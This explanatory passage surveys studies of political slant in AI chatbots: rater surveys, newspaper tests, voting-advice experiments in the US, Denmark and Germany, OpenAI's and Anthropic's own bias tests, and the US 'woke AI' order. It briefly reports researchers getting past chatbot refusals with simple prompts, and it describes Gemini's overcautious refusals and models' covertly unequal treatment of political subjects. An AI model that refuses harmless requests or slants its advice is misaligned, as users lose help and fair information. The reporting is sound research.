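Hall accepts that people may see a wrong answer as neutral and a correct one as slanted. In 2023, for example, most Americans wrongly thought crime was rising, so many raters might have called an accurate answer about it left-leaning. Training a model to score well with such raters could teach it to be vague about the facts.

The researchers' defence is that the answers to their questions, such as the one on the death penalty, depend mostly on values. The ratings by party support this defence, because Democrats saw the same slant as Republicans, which they should not have done if Republicans had merely mistaken facts for slant. The defence is weaker for a question about tariffs, where economic evidence supports some arguments more than others. Raters of any party can also mistake an unfamiliar argument for a slanted one.

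How slanted an answer seems is also different from how far it is from public opinion. Most Americans support the death penalty, so an answer defending it would match the majority view, but raters would probably call it right-leaning. A chatbot that consistently gave the average American's opinion could therefore do badly on this test.

The ratings also provide evidence against the third premise of the average-user argument, that a chatbot should say what the average user thinks. Free Systems reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers without a slant much higher than slanted ones, although partisans rated answers that favored their own party higher than other people did. Part of the preference for answers without a slant may arise because people are less inclined to call an answer slanted if they like it. The results from the neutral instructions are better evidence,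 because quality ratings rose when the researchers changed the answers. However, the raters were judging answers in a survey, and people may choose differently when they pick a chatbot for daily use.

### The Washington Post's test

In June 2026, the *Washington Post* put the same questions to newer models, as Schaul (2026) describes in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* The newspaper queried the models through an API, the interface that software developers use to build products on a model, and told them to write no more than 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level. A single reporter, in place of the 10,000 raters, then sorted each answer by whether it contained a left-leaning argument, a right-leaning one or both.

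The table combines figures from Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026) with the versions that The Decoder and others identified.

| Model | Only left-leaning arguments | Both | Only right-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% | 17% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% | 27% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% | 93% | 0% |

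These percentages are based on 30 answers per model. Grok gave 12 answers with only left-leaning arguments and 10 with only right-leaning ones, so the newspaper's finding that even Grok cited the left more often depends on a difference of two answers. GPT-5.5's lean is much clearer, with 24 left-only answers and one right-only answer. The shares stayed fairly stable when the *Post* asked every question five times and had a small OpenAI model sort the answers. Its labels matched the reporter's in 98% of cases.

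GPT-5.5's answers favored overturning *Citizens United*, the 2010 Supreme Court decision that loosened limits on corporate election spending. They also favored higher taxes on the wealthy, public health insurance for everyone and the abolition of the electoral college. At least some of these positions are popular. In a 2024 Pew survey, 63% of Americans wanted to choose the president by popular vote. On the death penalty, however, the answers from GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek's model both went against the majority's view. Counting left-leaning arguments can't show how far a model's answers are from the average American's views, because the majority sometimes holds the left-leaning position.

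In the *Post*'s test, Arya gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones. This was the most surprising result, because Gab says it built the model with "conservative principles" and Torba has boasted of the model's right-wing score on the Political Compass.

The most likely explanation is that the test left out Gab's instructions. The newspaper used its own system prompt, and nothing in its description suggests that it also included Gab's partisan one. If Arya's conservatism comes mainly from Gab's prompt, the test would have measured the underlying model, which probably learned from much the same web text as its rivals. Gab did not respond to the newspaper, so this is a guess, but it is consistent with what happened to Grok without xAI's instructions.

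### Criticism of the word limit and the sorting

A thirty-word answer leaves little room to present both sides of an argument. Anthropic told the *Post* that the test did not reflect how most people use Claude, which normally has more space to give context. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had used the same instructions but allowed longer answers.

One critic repeated the test with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, removing the restrictions in turn. The critic then also limited the test to questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. The table shows the share of answers that gave only left-leaning arguments.

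| Set-up | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The *Post*'s instructions | About 80% | 38% |
| Without the word limit | 62% | 17% |
| Without any of the instructions | 34% | 9% |
| Also without the fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

The word limit has a large effect, but removing the other instructions nearly halved both models' shares again. The critic suspected the line "Do not give the essay a title", because the word "essay" may prompt a model to argue for one side. This is tentative, since the differences between individual instructions were within the margin of error. If the critic is right, the problem also affects the 2025 study, which used the same line.

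One of the excluded questions was whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources. The *Post* counted an argument against conquest as left-leaning, although most Republicans would probably agree with it. Gemini was the only model that also offered an argument for conquest. This helped its score for balance, though some readers would consider it a fault to offer such an argument.

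OpenAI said it could not replicate the *Post*'s findings. The critic got a similar figure using the newspaper's instructions, so OpenAI may have tested ChatGPT in a more ordinary setting. Google also could not reproduce Gemini's few one-sided answers.

The sorting can also err in the opposite direction because, like the labels in the test by Fisher and colleagues, it records only whether an argument appears. A model could recommend the left's policy every time and still get a perfect score. When the critic had newer models judge the overall lean of GPT-5.5's answers to the remaining questions, without the *Post*'s instructions, they rated 67% at least slightly left of centre, but only about 11% solidly left. They rated 16% of Claude's answers as centre-left and 81% as favouring neither side.

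These scores call for some caution because other language models produced them, and Hall's research found that models' judgements of slant often differ from the public's. Still, they suggest that the *Post* exaggerated how often ChatGPT ignores the right's arguments under normal conditions, and that its sorting missed a milder preference for the left in answers that mention both sides.

Even the ranking of the models depends on the test. Vetto, a company that evaluates AI models, had a simulated user hold conversations of 26 to 30 messages with several of the same models, in 54 scenarios designed to draw them away from neutrality. Four models judged the results. Grok 4.3 did best, passing 72% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.8 passed 57% and GPT-5.5 passed 34%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most balanced model in the *Post*'s test, came last with 30%. A model that gives both sides in one short answer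 may still take a side when a user persists.

### Choosing candidates in the midterms

Voting advice leaves less room for argument about what counts as left or right, because the answer names a candidate. In Convovo's October 2026 test, Grok 4.7 mostly recommended Republicans, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol mostly recommended Democrats. The researchers named a race but not its candidates, asked each model whom to vote for, and told it not to "hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding". The models could search the web.

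The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, worked through the public data for the main sample of 479 races for Congress and governor. Each model answered three times per race:

| Answer | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Neither of these | 13 | 24 |
| Refused | 313 | 375 |
| Total | 1,437 | 1,437 |

The headline figures of 97% for the Democrats and 92% for the Republicans exclude refusals and other candidates. Across all responses, GPT recommended a Democrat 75% of the time and Grok recommended a Republican 66% of the time. Both models refused more than a fifth of the time despite being told to decide.

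GPT's choices were no closer to those of voters than Grok's were. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of a TechCrunch report, the two models agreed in fewer than 10% of races, and GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts. The prompt was meant to get past the models' usual caution, so the test came about as close as it could to asking for an unfiltered opinion, and the two models favoured opposite parties.

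### What the models looked up

Grok and GPT used different sources for their answers. Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide for 39% of its answers, the site of the conservative group Turning Point Action for 23%, and posts on X for 41%. They also included non-partisan sites such as Ballotpedia. GPT relied heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. OpenAI has content deals with the last three, so commercial agreements may affect which sources its models use.

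GPT more often looked up candidates' positions on healthcare and abortion, while Grok more often looked up immigration, taxes, crime and energy. GPT sometimes searched only for the Democrat, whereas Grok was more likely to search for both candidates. Grok's main exceptions were races in which the Republican faced a scandal, such as claims of sexual harassment.

Tapan Parikh, who led the study, turned off search for 30 races. Grok then mostly refused to choose. GPT, given the candidates' names, still picked the Democrat in 24 races, picked the Republican in one, and declined to choose in five. Parikh concluded that GPT had "mostly decided already" and that Grok's recommendations depended on its searches.

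The conclusion about GPT is well supported. The one about Grok is less certain, even though a larger run gave the same result. In that run, which covered all 479 races without search, Grok refused all three times in 441 races and GPT in 43. But 林 points out that the run also listed the candidates and their parties, so it changed two things at once. Grok's refusals also show only that it rarely reveals a lean without sources, and it may still have one. Grok wrote its own search terms, and a model that looks up crime and immigration first has already favoured the issues Republicans prefer to campaign on. Parikh also suspects that both models searched for reasons to support a lean they already had, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Grok's lean came from searching.

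The sources Grok uses may also vary with the question. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) traced what five models searched for and cited when voters asked about the 2026 Senate races. It found that Grok made heavy use of the *New York Times*, which is not a conservative voter guide. Both findings can be true, since a request for information about a race and an order to pick a winner may lead to quite different searches.

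The sources a chatbot uses can also tilt its advice without any apparent political intention. Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* (2026) describes an experiment in the last week of Japan's February 2026 election. Five models from three companies overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party to voters with left-leaning policy positions, although Japan has other parties on the left. The researchers attribute this to differences in which sources the models could access. If they are right, a party can gain recommendations by making its material easy for chatbots to find, whether or not many people support the party.

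### The refusals in the consumer apps

Most people never see the answers that Convovo collected. The ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps refused the same request. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is "objective by default". It said the test did not reflect what ChatGPT's users see, because the researchers had used a developer interface and a prompt demanding a recommendation. A separate test supports OpenAI's claim about what users see. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez, 2026) reports that ChatGPT endorsed a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, whether or not its memory was on.

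OpenAI's reply is a good answer to the claim that ChatGPT tells its users to vote for Democrats, but it is less informative about the underlying model. Parikh later got around the apps' refusals with simple prompts, and the recommendations largely matched the earlier ones. Other companies also build products on the same interface, and their users may not get ChatGPT's safeguards.

The refusal also covers only the most obvious kind of political advice. Parikh argues that a lean could still matter when someone asks which election issues are most important, or which candidate has the best position on one. These questions sound more like requests for information, so a chatbot is less likely to refuse them. The test did not measure how much the lean affects such answers, and a model that picks one party when forced may still describe both fairly.

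### Party advice in Denmark and Germany

A model that leans left will tend to recommend Democrats in the United States, but in a country with a dozen parties, its recommendations can be lopsided in ways that have little to do with left and right. *Researchers*, a University of Copenhagen news article about a study led by Stephanie Brandl, describes tests of several models in February and March 2026, including those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. The models' answers to a questionnaire for Danish election candidates placed all of them at the centre or to its left, near the Social Democrats and the green party The Alternative.

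Brandl and her colleagues then had chatbots recommend parties to invented voters, whose opinions they took from real candidates' answers. The chatbots recommended three parties disproportionately often: the Red–Green Alliance on the far left, the centrist Moderates, and Liberal Alliance, which wants lower taxes and a smaller state. Some models never recommended the Conservatives, the centre-right Venstre or the right-wing Denmark Democrats as the first choice.

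So models that placed themselves at or left of the centre still favoured one of the right-wing parties. Counting only first choices can produce this result. If a model ranks Liberal Alliance slightly above Venstre for every voter who wants lower taxes, Venstre could come second each time and never be counted. The researchers also question how well the models' training covers Danish politics, since most of the text is in English. A well-known party or one with a simple, distinctive programme could then have an advantage, though the study did not test this.

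In a German study, *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Saproza (2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash the policy preferences and priorities of 6,022 survey respondents and asked which party each should vote for. Saproza compared the advice with a clearer benchmark, a standard method that adds up the distances between a voter's positions and each party's, giving more weight to the issues the voter cares about most, and picks the closest party.

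Gemini recommended the far-right AfD about 1.5 times as often as the standard method did. It hardly ever recommended the left-wing Die Linke or the BSW, a party that combines left-wing economics with stricter immigration policy. One would expect the opposite if a chatbot's left lean carried over into its voting advice. But the standard method can also be wrong, because it depends on how researchers place the parties and weigh the issues, so the gap shows a disagreement between two methods more than a known error by one of them.

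Despite these distortions, following Gemini's advice would have led most respondents to a party closer to their own policy views. The benefit was greatest for people with little interest in politics or little formal education. Gemini based its advice on each person's stated preferences, so it didn't need an estimate of what the average German thinks.

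## OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests of their own models

Developers can measure political slant in ways outsiders can't, because they can see real conversations and retrain a model that does badly. OpenAI and Anthropic published their methods five weeks apart in late 2025. OpenAI grades individual answers against its own rules on objectivity, while Anthropic checks whether its chatbot helps equally well with requests from opposing political sides. Neither company compares its chatbot's answers with public opinion.

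### OpenAI's rules on objectivity

In the October 2025 version of its rules, the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) forbids its models to steer users towards any agenda of their own, and counts leaving out viewpoints or refusing to discuss a controversial subject as steering. On questions of fact, the model should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should usually explain the different views without taking a stance, but it should state clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong. If a user asks for an argument from one side, the model should normally write it.

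When an issue has several sides, the model should give the strongest arguments for each and divide space between them according to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". Public opinion can therefore affect how much space a view gets, though not which view the model recommends. The rule doesn't specify whose acceptance counts, so an answer about the death penalty could reasonably give supporters' arguments more space in a country where most people favour it than in one where most oppose it.

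In one example in the Spec, a user insists that the model pick a side, and an acceptable reply is to announce the result of an imaginary coin toss. A coin toss would pick each party about equally often, but GPT-6.1 Sol recommended Democrats about 37 times as often as Republicans in Convovo's midterm test.

Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can override the default. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI accepts that the user may not know about the instruction. OpenAI is stricter about ChatGPT itself, where third parties may not introduce slant that would make it harder for users to form informed opinions.

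### Five slants and five kinds of bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes how the company tested its models with about 500 prompts it had written, five on each of 100 topics. The topics came from the American parties' platforms and from cultural disputes. Each topic has a neutral question, a mildly liberal one, a mildly conservative one and an emotionally charged one from each side. The neutral question on immigration is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. In the charged liberal version, the user complains of "racist border militarization", and in the charged conservative version, the user claims that the country is "being invaded".

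A version of GPT-5 then graded the answers for five kinds of bias:

- **User invalidation:** dismissing the user's political view, for example by putting their words in scare quotes.
- **User escalation:** repeating and amplifying the user's political stance.
- **Personal political expression:** presenting a political opinion as the model's own.
- **Asymmetric coverage:** emphasising one legitimate view over others when the user hasn't asked for one side.
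- **Political refusals:** declining a political question without a reason that the Model Spec allows.

The final score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 reduced bias by about 30%, which would put its score between 0.07 and 0.10. The grading is so strict that even the reference answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity don't score zero. OpenAI tested only its own models, so the scores show its progress but not how it compares with competitors.

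All the models did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions, and showed moderate bias on charged ones. Biased answers usually gave an opinion, covered one side more fully or amplified the user's anger. Charged liberal prompts reduced objectivity more than charged conservative prompts did. This is consistent with the models already leaning slightly left, since an equal push in either direction would then move them further from the centre on the left than on the right.

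OpenAI excluded answers that rely on web search, because separate systems choose the sources. This leaves a considerable gap, since search made a large difference to Grok's voting advice and many people who ask about current politics will get an answer based on search results.

### Anthropic's paired requests

Anthropic had tested Claude for political bias by hand since February 2025. Its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an automated test that uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair approaches the same dispute from opposite sides. For example, one request might concern the Democrats' healthcare policies and the other the Republicans'. The requests ask for persuasive essays, stories, jokes, opinions or assessments of the evidence.

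Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the results on three measures. The main one, even-handedness, required similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence in both answers. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score poorly on it. The grader also recorded whether each answer acknowledged opposing perspectives and whether the model refused.

| Model | Even-handedness | Tested with its developer's system prompt |
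|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

Anthropic considers the top four scores similar. The gap between Claude and GPT-5 is harder to interpret, because Anthropic had recently added instructions about political balance to Claude's system prompt and tested GPT-5 without any. The company acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably affect even-handedness. The percentages also don't show which side got the better answers, so Llama's low score is not by itself evidence that it leans left or right.

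Grok's score is notable because the model came out the day after its predecessor posted antisemitic messages on X. The result gives some support to xAI's claim that Grok treats both sides fairly. But Anthropic sent each request separately, without a hostile thread for Grok to imitate.

On the other measures, Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers, compared with 35% for Sonnet 4.5, 34% for Grok and 31% for Llama. Llama refused 9% of requests, Opus 5%, Sonnet 3% and Grok almost none. Anthropic treats acknowledging opposing views as a good sign, but a user who asked for a persuasive essay may see it as unwanted hedging.

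### One pair of answers scored by both methods

Suppose a left-wing user writes that greedy employers are starving workers and asks whether the minimum wage should rise. The chatbot agrees that employers are greedy, says it personally supports a rise, and gives three detailed arguments for it. A right-wing user writes that politicians are strangling small businesses and asks whether the minimum wage should stay the same. The chatbot replies in two sentences that economists disagree about the effect on jobs and that the decision depends on the user's priorities.

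The scores below are invented too, but follow the two companies' descriptions.

| Measure | Answer to the left-wing user | Answer to the right-wing user |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: user invalidation | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI: user escalation | 0.8 | 0 |
| OpenAI: personal political expression | 0.9 | 0 |
| OpenAI: asymmetric coverage | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| OpenAI: political refusal | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI: final score | 0.8 | 0.1 |
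| Anthropic: opposing perspectives | No | Yes |
| Anthropic: refusal | No | No |
| Anthropic: even-handedness | Fails as a pair | Fails as a pair |

OpenAI's method detects the flattery of the left-wing user but finds almost nothing wrong with the other answer, because the grader isn't shown that a user on the opposite side got far more help. Anthropic's method detects that difference in help.

A chatbot can do well on Anthropic's main measure, even-handedness, by telling everyone they are right. Suppose the chatbot also flatters the right-wing user and gives three detailed arguments against a rise. The two answers would probably pass, because both users got equally thorough help, although neither answer would acknowledge the other side. OpenAI's average score would worsen from 0.45 to 0.8.

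The reverse can happen with persuasive essays. If a chatbot writes a strong essay for a higher minimum wage and a weak one against it, both may pass OpenAI's test because each user asked for one side, but the pair would fail Anthropic's.

### New scores and new rules in 2026

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reported even-handedness scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. These scores are at most two points higher than in 2025, and Anthropic had warned that results vary between runs, so they are not clear evidence of improvement. Most leading models score around 95% on this test, so it also does little to distinguish between them.

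The high scores are compatible with the *Washington Post*'s result for a slightly later model, Opus 4.8, which gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers. Most of Anthropic's requests specify which side the user wants to hear about, whereas the newspaper asked open questions. A model can argue well for either side on request and still favour one side when the question doesn't specify one.

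Anthropic reports even higher scores on a separate election test, 100% for Opus and 99.8% for Sonnet. That test measures whether a model refuses 300 harmful requests, such as writing election misinformation, and helps with 300 legitimate ones, such as drafting campaign material. It doesn't measure slant. Anthropic also covered political even-handedness and election integrity in a 2026 safety document for a new model. Three outside groups, including the Foundation for American Innovation and the Collective Intelligence Project, are reviewing how Claude handles free expression and political conversations.

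OpenAI's rules have changed more than its published scores. On October 29, 2026, it reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including honesty and human agency (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Objectivity is still the default. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one based on a guess about what they would like to hear.

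This rule addresses the behaviour that Törnberg and Schimmel measured. A user who writes "as a conservative Republican" has described themselves without requesting a conservative answer, so the model should not change its political position. But under the new Spec, models should also use past conversations and memories to understand people's preferences. A model that remembers a user's politics would have to use that knowledge to judge, say, which issues interest them, without letting it bias the answer, and this may be hard to train.

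The Spec describes an aim, and OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" it, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts line by line. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), he found them similar in philosophy and practice, but complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases.

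### Training a model to treat both sides alike

Tests of paired answers can also serve as a training signal. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) at the Center for AI Safety tried this in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. Co-author Dan Hendrycks had suggested election results as a guide to chatbots' politics.

The researchers were looking for "covert political bias", in which a model states no opinion but treats comparable subjects differently. Asked to criticise Christianity, GPT-5.5 listed a wide range of harms and attributed them to the religion and its institutions. Asked to criticise Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and blamed extremist movements and particular societies. Someone who saw only one of these answers might think it reasonable.

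Phan and colleagues assembled 50 pairs of subjects, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan or socialism and capitalism, and had models argue for and against each. A judge model, guided by a list of 38 rhetorical techniques, compared the framing of the paired answers to produce a score called "sentiment consistency". The judge also rated how helpful each answer was, and the researchers called the average "helpfulness consistency". That name is misleading, because a model that is half-helpful to everyone gets the same average as one that is fully helpful to one side and useless to the other.

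They then trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model from Alibaba, on about 1,000 prompts. For each prompt in one half, Gemini 3.1 Pro had written a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer. Gemini rated Qwen's answers from 1 (left) to 5 (right), and the reward was highest at 3. They multiplied this reward by one for helpfulness, so a perfectly balanced but evasive answer received a low reward. For the other half, the reward depended only on helpfulness.

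| Model | Sentiment consistency | Average helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |

Anthropic's test is better evidence, because a model should improve on the measures its training rewarded. The test's requests are quite different from those in the training, and Qwen's even-handedness still rose from 82% to 98%. That was higher than the score of any leading model the researchers tested, including GPT-5.5 at 90% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 91%.

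Instructions alone did less. When Phan and colleagues tried Anthropic's public system prompt for even-handedness on Claude models, the framing became more consistent but the answers became less helpful, by about the same amount. The prompt may mostly encourage caveats, which would explain both changes, because Anthropic counts caveats in a model's favour while the helpfulness judge marks them down.

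The training also depends on what counts as the middle. If Gemini's left-leaning examples were milder than its right-leaning ones, the midpoint between them would lie to the right, and Qwen would learn to treat that point as balanced. The researchers checked the examples for this problem but had no human-written ones to compare them with. They also acknowledge that the midpoint isn't necessarily what most people think, and suggest a simulated citizens' assembly for developers who want their models to follow a consensus.

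Equal treatment can also be inaccurate. If only one of two politicians has been convicted of fraud, an honest critic will be harder on that one. Consistency training works only if whoever chooses the pairs picks subjects that deserve similar treatment.

### Can companies and their models grade themselves?

Both companies chose their own definition of bias, wrote the questions and used their own model as the main grader. Anthropic also trains Claude to have traits similar to those the test measures, such as answering so that nobody could identify it as liberal or conservative. A high score for Claude therefore shows that the training worked, but not that Anthropic chose the right traits to train for.

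Claude showed no obvious sign of favouring itself as a grader, since it gave Gemini and Grok slightly higher scores. Anthropic also released its requests and grading instructions, so others can check its results. OpenAI published only examples and a simplified version of the grader's instructions. When Phan's team reused Anthropic's requests, Grok 4.3 scored only 53%, far below the 96% Anthropic had reported for Grok 4. A good result for one version is therefore a poor guide to the next, although the two scores aren't directly comparable because the model, the settings and probably the grader had changed.

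Anthropic mainly checked its grader by comparing it with GPT-5. The two models agreed on whether a pair was even-handed 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. Both figures are high partly because most pairs pass. Two graders who each approved 90% of pairs at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

The gap between Claude's and GPT-5's grades was widest for Llama 4, the model with the worst score, in a 250-prompt comparison described in the appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer only remarked that the issue was complex or made a visibly weaker case, while Claude failed such pairs. Llama's 66% score therefore depends partly on how strictly Claude applied the instructions.

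Agreement between two models also can't rule out a slant they share. If both lean left, both may mistake a mildly left-wing answer for a neutral one. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall avoided this by asking thousands of people, though their raters judged only how slanted an answer seemed. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* proposes asking human raters a more demanding question, whether the answer includes a fair representation of their view. The best answer is the one with the highest approval from whichever side approves of it least. If 85% of the left and 50% of the right approve of one answer, and 65% of each side approve of another, the second is more neutral. This method gives the public a say in what counts as fair without requiring the chatbot to adopt anyone's opinion, but surveying people about every answer would be expensive.

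The choice of questions also limits these tests. Anthropic mainly used American disputes, and OpenAI began with American English, though it says early results from other regions show the same kinds of bias. Pairs of opposed requests suit a country with two main parties better than Denmark, where a chatbot could be fair to left and right overall and still neglect several parties. Anthropic also graded only the first answer to a short prompt, so its test would miss much of the sycophancy that Nogueira's team found in longer debates.

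Neither method checks whether the answers are true. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, an October 2025 press article, argues that OpenAI's test is about preventing such validation, not seeking truth. The same criticism applies to Anthropic, whose grader checks for evidence of similar strength on both sides. A chatbot could pass by inventing equally convincing studies for each side, or fail by giving an honest account of a dispute in which the evidence favours one side. OpenAI limits this problem by requiring balance only where several "legitimate viewpoints" exist, but the company and its grader decide which viewpoints qualify.

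### How under 0.01% and 80% can both be correct

OpenAI also applied its method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that under 0.01% of ChatGPT responses showed any sign of political bias. Eight months later, the *Washington Post* found that 80% of GPT-5.5's answers contained only left-leaning arguments.

The main difference is which answers were counted. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 100 in a million ChatGPT responses are biased, but that million includes recipes, computer code and job applications. The *Post* counted 30 answers, all to contentious political questions.

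The denominator can't explain the whole gap, though. Anthropic found that about 5.75% of US conversations with Claude were political. If the same share of ChatGPT's responses are political, that is 57,500 in a million, and 100 biased responses would be only 0.17% of them. The *Post*'s rate could hold across all political responses only if no more than 125 responses in a million were political.

The rest of the gap must come from differences in the conditions and in what each test counts as bias. Without the newspaper's instructions, GPT-5.5's share of left-only answers fell to 34%. Many political conversations are also about things like how a law works, which are easier to answer without taking sides. The newspaper counted any answer that lacked a right-leaning argument as biased. OpenAI's graders use a scale on which even the company's own reference answers score above zero, so a sign of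 bias must mean a score above some threshold. OpenAI doesn't state that threshold, the size of the sample or how much of it was political. The models differed too, since GPT-5.5 did not exist when OpenAI made its estimate.

Neither number is much use to someone about to ask ChatGPT about immigration. The useful figure would be the share of ordinary political questions that get slanted answers, which OpenAI could calculate from the conversations it has already graded.

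## The US order against "woke AI"

OpenAI and Anthropic each decide what counts as political bias in their own tests. The US government now also sets conditions for the language models it buys, under an order President Trump signed in July 2025. But the incident that critics of "woke AI" cite most often involved pictures rather than text.

### Gemini's historical images

In February 2024, users of X posted pictures that Google's Gemini had made. When they asked for German soldiers of 1943, the results included a Black man and an Asian woman in uniform. Gemini also drew Black Vikings, a female pope and American Founding Fathers who weren't white. It refused some requests for pictures of white people but fulfilled similar requests for other groups.

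Google had adjusted Gemini to correct a fault in image models, which can exaggerate the imbalances in the pictures they learn from. When Bloomberg tested another image model, Stable Diffusion, in 2023, about 3% of its pictures of judges showed women, although about 34% of American judges were women. One remedy is to add words to a request before it reaches the image model. Margaret Mitchell, who once co-led Google's AI ethics team, told the *Washington Post* that a system could turn a request for a portrait of a chef into one for an Indigenous chef. Google had not published its method, so she was describing how such adjustments can work in general.

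Adding words in this way does little harm when a request leaves the person's race and sex open. But a request for a German soldier of 1943 largely settles both without mentioning either, so a rule that only checks whether they are mentioned will add words when it shouldn't.

Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people on February 22. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice-president, admitted in a blog post that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people without accounting for requests where a range was clearly wrong. He also admitted that the model had become much more cautious than intended and refused harmless requests. He said Google had not wanted Gemini to create inaccurate historical images or refuse to depict any group. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, told staff that some of Gemini's responses had shown bias and were "completely unacceptable".

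The incident is strong evidence that a developer's deliberate correction can make a model less accurate. It doesn't support the claim that an uncorrected model shows what ordinary people think, because an image model without the correction reproduces the imbalances in its training pictures.

### How "woke AI" became a government phrase

The label "woke AI" was in use before Gemini. In December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT's release, Musk wrote that training AI to be woke, which he equated with lying, was deadly. Conservative writers soon collected requests that ChatGPT would fulfil for one political side but not the other. These examples mostly persuaded people who already distrusted the developer, since rewording a request often changed the answer. Gemini's pictures persuaded more people because anyone could see the error, whatever their politics.

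Republican politicians then took up the complaint. In its 2024 platform, the party said President Biden's order on AI imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance recalled image generators that had shown a Black George Washington and female American soldiers in the First World War.

Trump's Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), gives three examples. In the first, a "major AI model" changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings. In the second, a model refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but did so for other races. In the third, a model insisted that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Press reports from early 2024 attributed all three kinds of answer to Gemini, although the order's wording suggests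 several models. The published case for the order therefore relies heavily on one product's failures about 17 months earlier.

The examples also involve different faults. The pictures of the Founding Fathers were false, so an accuracy requirement would cover them. The refusal was unequal treatment. The answer about the apocalypse was a moral judgement, which fact-checking can't settle, however strange most people may find it.

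### Neutrality, disclosure or mirroring?

The order allows federal agencies to buy only language models developed in line with two "Unbiased AI Principles". It does not restrict what companies may sell to other customers.

The first is truth-seeking. A model must give truthful answers to factual questions and put objectivity, scientific inquiry and accuracy about history first. Where the reliable evidence has gaps or conflicts, its answers must make that clear.

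The order's second principle is ideological neutrality. Models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". DEI, or diversity, equity and inclusion, refers to policies meant to give under-represented groups fair access and treatment. The order counts several things as DEI in AI. Some are faults by almost any standard, such as suppressing facts about race or sex. Others are ideas, including unconscious bias and systemic racism. The order lists the "incorporation" of these ideas as a problem, without distinguishing between explaining them and endorsing them.

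A second sentence forbids developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgements in a model's outputs, unless the user prompts them or they are "readily accessible" to the user. The order also directs the budget office to let sellers meet this requirement by disclosing their system prompts, specifications or test results.

The order sets no standard based on what voters or users think, so it does not require models to mirror public opinion. A model that gave the majority's opinion on every issue would have no special protection, and it could breach the second principle if its developer had built in those opinions without making them visible.

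It is harder to tell whether the order requires neutrality or only disclosure, because it mentions both. Suppose a company instructs its chatbot to argue for lower taxes and shows that instruction on every screen. The company seems to satisfy the sentence about hidden judgements, but its chatbot is hardly a neutral, nonpartisan tool. If disclosure is enough, agencies can buy openly partisan models. If the order also requires neutrality, the exception does little more than let users ask for a particular perspective.

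Because the order bans "intentionally" encoding judgements, the ban would apply more easily to deliberate political instructions in a system prompt, such as those xAI wrote for Grok, than to a left lean that no developer is known to have intended. Only the order's broader demand for neutrality could cover both.

### What the budget office asked sellers to disclose

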